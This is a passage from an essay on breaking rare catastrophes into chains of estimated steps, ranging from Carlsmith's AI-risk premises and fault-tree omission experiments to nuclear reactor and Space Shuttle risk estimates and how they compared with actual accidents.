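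Carlsmith partly agreed with Soares on one premise. In his replies to Soares, he wrote that he had been thinking of revising the fifth probability, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely linked to worlds in which it disempowers everyone than he had allowed. Raising that probability from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 7.7%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. AI has advanced so quickly since then that 65% now looks low for the first premise as well. Setting it to 100% and keeping the other original probabilities gives 7.9%, but those probabilities should probably change too, because there is less time to make such systems safe if they arrive early.

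Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their views on the six premises, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave figures that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave an overall probability of 1%, although the medians of their answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. In both cases the overall figure is higher than the product, as Yudkowsky would predict. Neither gap proves much, though, because an overall figure may include routes outside the six premises, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

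Such an estimate is far from reproducible, so it is an informed estimate at best. Even so, the separate premises show where people disagree. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and Kokotajlo gave it 75%. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. The overall estimates, 1% from the superforecasters and 5% from Carlsmith, don't show this difference.

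The main defence of writing the premises down is that readers can see where they disagree. Carlsmith offered his numbers because he thought they would lead to more productive disagreement than a phrase like "significant risk". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled that his team had wanted even readers who did not trust them to be able to follow their reasoning and point out where it went wrong. He also argued in the original report that a direct forecast, or one with very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) he still called the estimate a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy".

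### When two breakdowns disagree

Two correct breakdowns of the same event must give the same probability if their inputs are right. If they give different probabilities, at least one input is wrong, and the size of the gap puts a lower limit on the error. For example, if one breakdown gives 2% and another gives 18%, they differ by a factor of nine, so at least one is wrong by a factor of three or more, whatever the true probability is. But two breakdowns that agree may both be wrong, especially if the same person supplied the numbers for both and adjusted them to match.

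Comparing the breakdowns can also show which estimates are inconsistent. In his six-premise version, Soares was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems, so the premise about the difficulty of making them safe meant the same as in his three-premise version. Yet he gave it 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. He also gave 95% to the short version's final premise, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. In the long version he split this premise into three parts and gave them 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 90%. These two small inconsistencies account for the whole drop from 77% to 69%.

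Two breakdowns can seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of how humanity might avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance that it would. Soares replied that this was the same calculation, because humanity is still safe if any one of the six premises fails. He said a real test would list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. As an illustration, he suggested at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Estimates that sound moderate at every step can therefore give a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on whether catastrophe or survival requires every step to happen.

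Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. It might, for instance, have less than 20 years and still survive. The chance of survival could then be higher than 22.5%. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when one or more fail, the total chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%.

When every condition in a chain is necessary for an event, the probability that they all hold is an upper limit on the event's probability. When the conditions are together sufficient, it is a lower limit, and when they are both necessary and sufficient, it is the event's probability. Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe but not all necessary, so his 5% is a lower limit, as he said himself. If Soares's three conditions are sufficient for survival but not all necessary, 22.5% is a lower limit on the probability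 of survival. The two figures are then compatible, and more than 70% of the probability is assigned to neither outcome.

Carlsmith thought that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Breaking up an argument well therefore means finding the steps it actually has, without adding more. If some factor links the steps, he suggested making it a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that premise could be that he was an unusually effective campaigner, as long as the analyst also includes the chance that he wins without being one.

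In the five-step attack, the attacker's skill links the steps. An analyst can put skill at the start of the event tree, calculate the chance of success for each branch (59% for skilled attackers, 0.001% for unskilled ones) and average the two. The analyst then gets the correct 29.5% without having to guess how much success at one step should raise the chance at the next. But the analyst has to know that skill links the steps and what share of attackers are skilled. If that share were 20% instead of 50%, the answer would be 11.8%.

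## Missing scenarios and mistaken models

An analyst can allow for a common cause, or a whole scenario, only after noticing it. An overlooked cause adds nothing to a fault tree's total, as if its probability were zero. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for instance, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. If they had drawn a fault tree for those systems, it would have lacked that branch, and better figures for the other branches would not have made up for the omission.

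This would matter less if people who looked at an incomplete tree could tell roughly how much was missing.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The tree had six main branches, most of which listed detailed causes (such as lights left on, under "battery"), and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many delays each branch would account for.

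Some students saw the full tree, and others saw it without three of its main branches. All of them were told in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same three researchers, gives the average answers.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First shortened tree (29 students) | Second shortened tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
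| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | removed |
| Starting system | 0.195 | removed | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | removed |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | removed | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | removed |
| Mischief | 0.051 | removed | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| *Correct share for "all other problems"* | | *0.468* | *0.611* |

In the first shortened tree, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen from 0.078 to 0.468 to cover the three missing branches. It rose only to 0.140. About a sixth of the missing share went to that category, and the students spread the rest over the remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

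A small sample of 29 professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, made the same mistake. Their figure for "all other problems" rose from 0.060 to 0.215, when it should have reached 0.441. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which is slightly harsh, since the mechanics assigned about 40% of the missing share to the catch-all category.

If an analyst knows from records how often the three branches left in the first shortened tree cause a failure, and uses the students' 0.140 to allow for everything else, the total will be 38% too low. With the mechanics' figures it will be 29% too low. These errors are measured against the shares given by people who saw the full tree, which nobody checked against real breakdowns. Errors of this size are tolerable for many purposes, but a car is a familiar machine, and someone assessing a new technology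 may be missing far more than three branches.

Splitting one branch into two also led people to give the two parts a larger combined share than they had given the whole. Adding more detail to the tree made little difference.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias. People may fail to think of causes that the tree leaves out. They may count a missing cause under one of the remaining headings, such as treating a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that the first explanation accounted for much of the bias and that unclear headings added to it. Trust in the tree accounted for none of it, so warning people to be suspicious of a tree probably won't help much.

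A fourth explanation is that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) supports this with five studies. "All other problems" would start at one seventh in the full tree and one quarter in a shortened one, whichever branches were removed. That 1.75-fold increase is close to the 1.8-fold increase among students who saw the first shortened tree, but well below the near tripling among those who saw the second. The explanation also accounts for why splitting a branch makes it seem more important, since each part starts with its own share.

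The pull towards equal shares weakens as people learn more about the subject, but the 2005 studies found it even in top experts in decision analysis. The effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several of those experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, but the effects were weaker and varied with the question. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that asking for a range instead of a single probability does not remove the problem.

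The obvious remedy is to list more causes in the tree. Dubé-Rioux and Russo considered this in a 1988 study that found the same bias in professional managers. Each listed cause gets its own estimate, and *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general reason to expect that estimate to be higher than if the cause were left unlisted. People judge events as they are described, and an event seems more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen.

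However, a search for more causes may not help people judge what is still missing. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to list more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list fewer. Finding more reasons was harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left. Further experiments indicated that people who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling of difficulty, while better-informed people relied on the reasons themselves. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program* (1977), a report on research for the US Defense Department, describes similarly mixed results. Having people list every example they could remember improved their estimates of a category's size in one task and made no difference in another. The report warns that listing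 may make people more confident even where it does not help.

### The leak term

Analysts can give the missing causes a branch of their own, known as a leak term. It does the job of the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios. If the leak has probability λ and is independent of the listed causes, the OR rule becomes

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

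In the earlier example of a system with ten critical parts, a leak of 5% raises the chance of a breakdown from 9.6% to 14.1%. The leak matters much more in a system that looks very safe. If each of the ten parts has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the listed causes add up to 1 in 100,000, and a leak of 1 in 1,000 would account for 99% of the total. Some models of AI risk omit the leak, which is equivalent to setting it to zero.

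A chain of steps can also include a leak term for other routes to the same outcome. The "percentage point or two" that Carlsmith would have added for catastrophes outside his six premises was a leak term, though he didn't call it one.

Nothing in the tree can show how large the leak should be. The ten failure rates would be the same whether the leak were zero or 50%, because each describes a listed cause. The rules of probability do not help either. They require the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1, but that is useful only with a complete list of outcomes. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that standard probability frameworks assume such a list exists, although in many practical situations it is incomplete or open to dispute.

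Reviewers may find omissions without knowing how many remain. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably drawing on experience of what trees for similar problems typically left out. That experience is a reasonable basis for judging the hundredth pump system, but nobody has it for the first system of its kind.

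The evidence therefore has to come from outside the tree, ideally from a count of failures in similar systems, whatever their cause. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, though engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams at all. An engineer whose tree gave 1 in 100,000 would have needed a good reason to believe that the dam was more than 300 times safer than other new dams. Without such a reason, the engineer should have assigned most of the difference to the leak.

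Analysts can also check how many past failures had causes that were already in the trees. If 80 out of 100 did, they might divide the total for the listed causes by 0.8. This requires a long record of failures, which a new technology does not have. Accidents in nuclear power and spaceflight that happened in ways the models had left out do give some idea of what even experienced engineers miss. Without a long record, though, analysts have to guess the size of the leak. The experiments with the car suggest that their guess will usually be too small, and if people do lean towards equal shares, it will shrink as they list more branches, even trivial ones.

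### When the argument itself is wrong

A tree with every branch in place can still give the wrong answer if the theory behind it is false or somebody has made a mistake in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument for it is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

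P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The sound case then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

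With the same two guesses, the effect on other calculated risks is as follows.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | almost 100% |

The last row is a real case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Mangano said in a talk at Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Once a calculated risk is far below the flaw term, reducing it further barely changes the overall risk estimate.

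Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on how often risk assessments are flawed, but some figures exist for scientific papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. *Can We Trust PSA?* reports that the technique most PRA software uses to calculate results from nuclear event trees and fault trees gives wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases.

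A feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong 10% of the time. They were not specialists and they answered quickly, but a specialist who feels sure of an argument is also relying partly on a feeling.

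Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory didn't include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all sound, so even a 99.9% chance for each leaves about a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

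Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists calculated that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the rate at which cosmic rays collide in space and the fact that stars are not constantly exploding. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

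The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival would therefore look the same to its inhabitants even if such disasters were common and they had been lucky. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. The flaw did not mean that the collider was more dangerous than the physicists had thought, but it had gone unnoticed in an important safety argument, and the new limit depended on a complex model of how planets form.

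The weakest part of the formula is P(X given not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC. In the worked case, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the answer to 1 in 10,000, while changing it to one in a billion brings the answer back to one in a billion. The formula therefore cannot make an unreliable risk estimate reliable.

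It does show what someone must believe to take the reported figure at face value. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, a reported risk of one in a billion is roughly right only if the chance of catastrophe would be well below one in a million even if the argument were flawed. That claim needs its own defence, which safety reports seldom give. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster if there were one would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

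A defender of the collider could answer that a flaw in the safety argument removes a reason for reassurance but is not itself evidence of danger. P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, would then be roughly what a well-informed person would have estimated before reading the argument. For a speculative danger, that might be very low. This seems a fair reply, but the estimate then depends on a judgement about how plausible the danger is, and the precision of the original calculation no longer matters much.

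Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism for such a disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, so the two risks cancel out. Their argument also allows some tiny probabilities to be trusted. Lottery operators can rely on chances smaller than one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works and can check their calculations against the results of a great many tickets.

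Analysts can reduce the chance of a flaw by having other people repeat the calculations, or by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for using three arguments. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. But arguments from the same physicists, using some of the same physics, can share a mistake, and multiplying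 their chances of failure would then repeat the error of ignoring a common cause.

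## The record in nuclear power and spaceflight

Reactors and spacecraft sometimes fail, so engineers can check their risk estimates against actual failures, which nobody can do for the calculated risk of a collider destroying the Earth. Engineers have spent half a century estimating how often reactors and spacecraft fail, with data on the parts, large budgets and time to learn from mistakes. If decomposition gives reliable risk numbers for rare disasters anywhere, it should do so in these two fields.

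### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if the cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

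In 1972 the Commission set out to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that worked for three years and spent about $4 million. The newly created NRC published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

The team concentrated on accidents that melt the reactor's core, because only melting fuel can release large amounts of radioactivity. They examined two reactors in detail and drew event trees that traced thousands of paths from a starting event, such as a burst pipe, to a melted core. Few of the safety systems on those paths had ever failed as a whole, so the team drew a fault tree for each system and filled it in with failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and error rates for operators and maintenance workers. Finally, they combined the possible releases with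 weather records and census data, which gave 140,000 cases to calculate.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. The study team thought most melts would kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many in an American city. They thought these probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five.

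Experience could not yet confirm any of this, so the estimate of 1 in 20,000 depended almost entirely on the trees. The NRC pointed out that commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a fuel melt. But even if each reactor had a 1.5% chance of a melt each year, 300 times the calculated figure, there would have been a 5% chance of no melts in that time.

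### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead an outside review. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. They wrote that a factor of five was too small but could not say what the right factor was. In a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report), Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

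Their best-known criticism concerned failures with a common cause. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, and Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If instead one single-rod failure in 100 comes from a fault that disables all three, they all fail once in a million attempts. The team had no data to choose between these estimates, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

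Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". Nobody believed the one-in-a-trillion figure, and there was no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two would have been 500 times higher than the team's answer. There was some evidence to use instead, because testers had once found the whole shutdown system out of order at a US-designed reactor in Germany. From that one event in 659 reactor-years of experience, Lewis and colleagues calculated a failure rate for the system four to five times higher than the one in WASH-1400.

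Lewis and colleagues found other reasons to widen the bands. The team had applied results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the differences between them, although many of the others lacked a device that cut one type of risk tenfold. Some inputs were expert opinions. Lewis and colleagues accepted these where the experts had plenty of experience, comparing them to racecourse odds, which match the results well over time. They were more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel pressure vessel around the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, later complained that risk studies still treated these vessels as fail-proof, even though the Yankee Rowe plant had to close because radiation had made its vessel so brittle.

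Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the calculations did not account for operators improvising, as those at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. Lewis and colleagues could not determine whether these errors were larger than the ones that made reactors look safer.

They also disagreed about accident scenarios missing from the analysis. Some thought these could multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation should have produced early signs of anything worse. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any analysis of so complex a machine could justify high confidence in a meltdown rate far below what experience alone had shown.

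In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented reactor risks as very small compared with other dangers, and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but they were to calculate absolute failure probabilities only where they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or show that the estimate erred on the safe side.

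### What three accidents revealed

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a valve that stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the method, credits the accident with reviving PRA, because WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important dangers. Lewis and colleagues had complained a few months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding.

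The prediction was less complete than this suggests. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, blame the melt mainly on poor diagnostic equipment in the control room. WASH-1400's estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail did not account for this problem, so its trees included the right accident sequence but with too low a probability.

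At Chernobyl in 1986, operators caused the accident by taking actions that nobody had expected. Analysts call these errors of commission, as opposed to errors of omission, such as skipping a step in a procedure. Errors of commission can't all be listed in advance, because they aren't limited to the steps of a procedure. Benjamin and colleagues note that risk models usually left them out.

Fukushima is harder to classify. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. This was a textbook common-cause failure, and analysts had listed floods and earthquakes as hazards since WASH-1400. Benjamin and colleagues therefore count Fukushima as a known risk, but they concede that others would call it an underappreciated one. One such accident is not enough evidence to tell whether the risk estimate was too low or the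 plant was very unlucky.

### Predicted and observed core melts

By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the rate WASH-1400 predicted, though other ways of counting give different rates.

| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
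|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
| Melted reactors worldwide (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times higher |
| Accidents worldwide, up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times higher |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | roughly 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
| Accidents from causes already in the models | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times higher |

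Each row can be defended. WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled reactors, which favours the US count. That scope excludes Chernobyl, a Soviet design, and Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966 but was cooled by liquid sodium. Counting every melted reactor makes sense if the question is how many will melt, but the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. The third row covers the period closest to the prediction, before the industry had learned from its accidents, although a count that stops just after an accident tends to make the accident rate look high.

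The last row suggests that the engineers were good at estimating the accidents they had thought of. But that conclusion depends on classifying Fukushima as a known risk, and a regulator also needs to know about the accidents they hadn't thought of.

There have also been too few accidents to estimate the rate precisely. With three in 15,000 reactor-years, standard methods give a 95% range for the true rate of about one in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 1,700. The 1975 estimate falls just inside that range. The study's uncertainty factor of five allowed for rates as high as one in 4,000, so the observed rate is within the study's range in some rows of the table and outside it in others.

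People were arguing over what to count long before there were three accidents. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) tested the estimate against commercial reactors in the United States, then worldwide, and then with the US Navy's reactors added. It concluded that the predicted melt rate could not be too low. The Navy's record made a large difference because it was so long, about 2,000 reactor-years in 1978, compared with 300 for the largest commercial reactors. Lewis and colleagues doubted that it applied to power plants.

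A contractor also defended WASH-1400, in a report comparing the Lewis review with earlier critiques by the power industry's research institute, EPRI. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average melt rate was most likely 12 times too high, and that if it was too low, the factor was less than four. The later record suggests the rate was too low. But the report also judged the study's error bars to be 13 times too small, which supports the Lewis committee's main complaint.

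### The Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA told the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. In January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that managers put it at 1 in 100,000 per flight, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

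The managers did not get their figure from a fault tree. NASA had stopped doing risk analysis during the Apollo programme to avoid alarming the public with high risk estimates, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or ought to be.

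A simple count of past failures would have been more useful. NASA's range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for a mature solid-fuel rocket. He thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

Feynman made a similar estimate for unexpected failures in the main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this is at least one new kind of failure per 500 engine-missions. His estimate is in effect a leak term, based on how often unexpected failures had occurred before. The manufacturer's engineers put the engines'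 total risk at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 67, with a 95% range from about 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is well within that range. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million.

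Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the PRA that NASA had built up over 30 years to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report that this gave a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper account quoted by Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the *Challenger* accident. On the newspaper's figures, the chance that all 24 flights before the accident would succeed was only about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or the hindsight estimates may be somewhat too high.

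Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The successful flights also misled officials about the danger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets to as much as a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning. Over the whole program, the risk fell almost tenfold, mainly in steps after accidents had exposed its causes. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle, and Hamlin estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80%.

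Before *Challenger*, a PRA would have estimated the risk better than the managers did, but would still have missed most of it. Benjamin and colleagues took Hamlin's figures and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the real risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown. The true ratio could be higher, because this method counts only the problems that were later discovered.

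They made similar comparisons for other launch vehicles and used them to develop guidance on how much an analyst should add to a calculated risk for dangers not yet recognised.

| Type of system | Suggested addition | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with the risk no longer falling | None | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| New, but with familiar technology and little time pressure | About the calculated risk again | Early Delta flights |
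| New, with moderate time pressure | About 2 times the calculated risk | Early Atlas flights |
| New technology, with heavy time pressure and safety no higher a priority than cost or schedule | About 4 times | Early Shuttle flights |
| New technology, with extreme time pressure | Up to 9 times | Early Soyuz and Molniya flights |

This gives an analyst some outside evidence for the size of a leak term, but the evidence is thin because most of the rows rest on only one or two programmes. The cut-off of 125 also looks convenient, since it falls just after the Shuttle's last unforeseen fatal failure, the loss of *Columbia* on the 113th flight. All these programmes had enough failures to learn from, and they corrected faults after each one. A technology whose first failure could be a catastrophe would not have that opportunity.

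### When several teams assess the same plant

A reliable risk estimate must also be reproducible. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy tested reproducibility in a series of exercises in which different teams analysed the same system. In the second, the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty and eventually agree on standard procedures for failures that share a cause, which Rasmussen's team had handled with a square root.

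The ASSURANCE project did the same for the chemical industry. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams' analyses of the same ammonia store. The teams' estimates of how often a given accident would happen differed widely, but the teams that used probabilities agreed quite well on which accidents were the most important.

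In a Dutch exercise, *Benchmark risk analysis models*, users of five sets of tools assessed an imaginary plant, and their results differed by about a factor of ten. The organisers considered this a great improvement on earlier exercises. The differences were largest where the official manuals described a method poorly. The organisers doubted that the results could get much closer unless the law required everyone to follow the manuals.

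Legal rules of that kind would make the teams' answers agree but not necessarily make them right, since every team would share any mistake in the manuals. The answers can't be checked against an accident record because the plant is imaginary. With a tenfold spread, one competent team could estimate a plant's risk as well below a regulator's limit while another estimated it as well above.

### Why very small probabilities cannot be tested

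More testing would settle such disagreements if the probabilities were not so small. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For small p the answer is close to

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident gave an upper limit of about 12%, so the record was compatible with NASA's later estimate of 1 in 9 for the earliest flights. The same rule gives the number of trials without a failure needed to support a claimed failure rate.

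| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free record needed | In practice |
|---|---|---|
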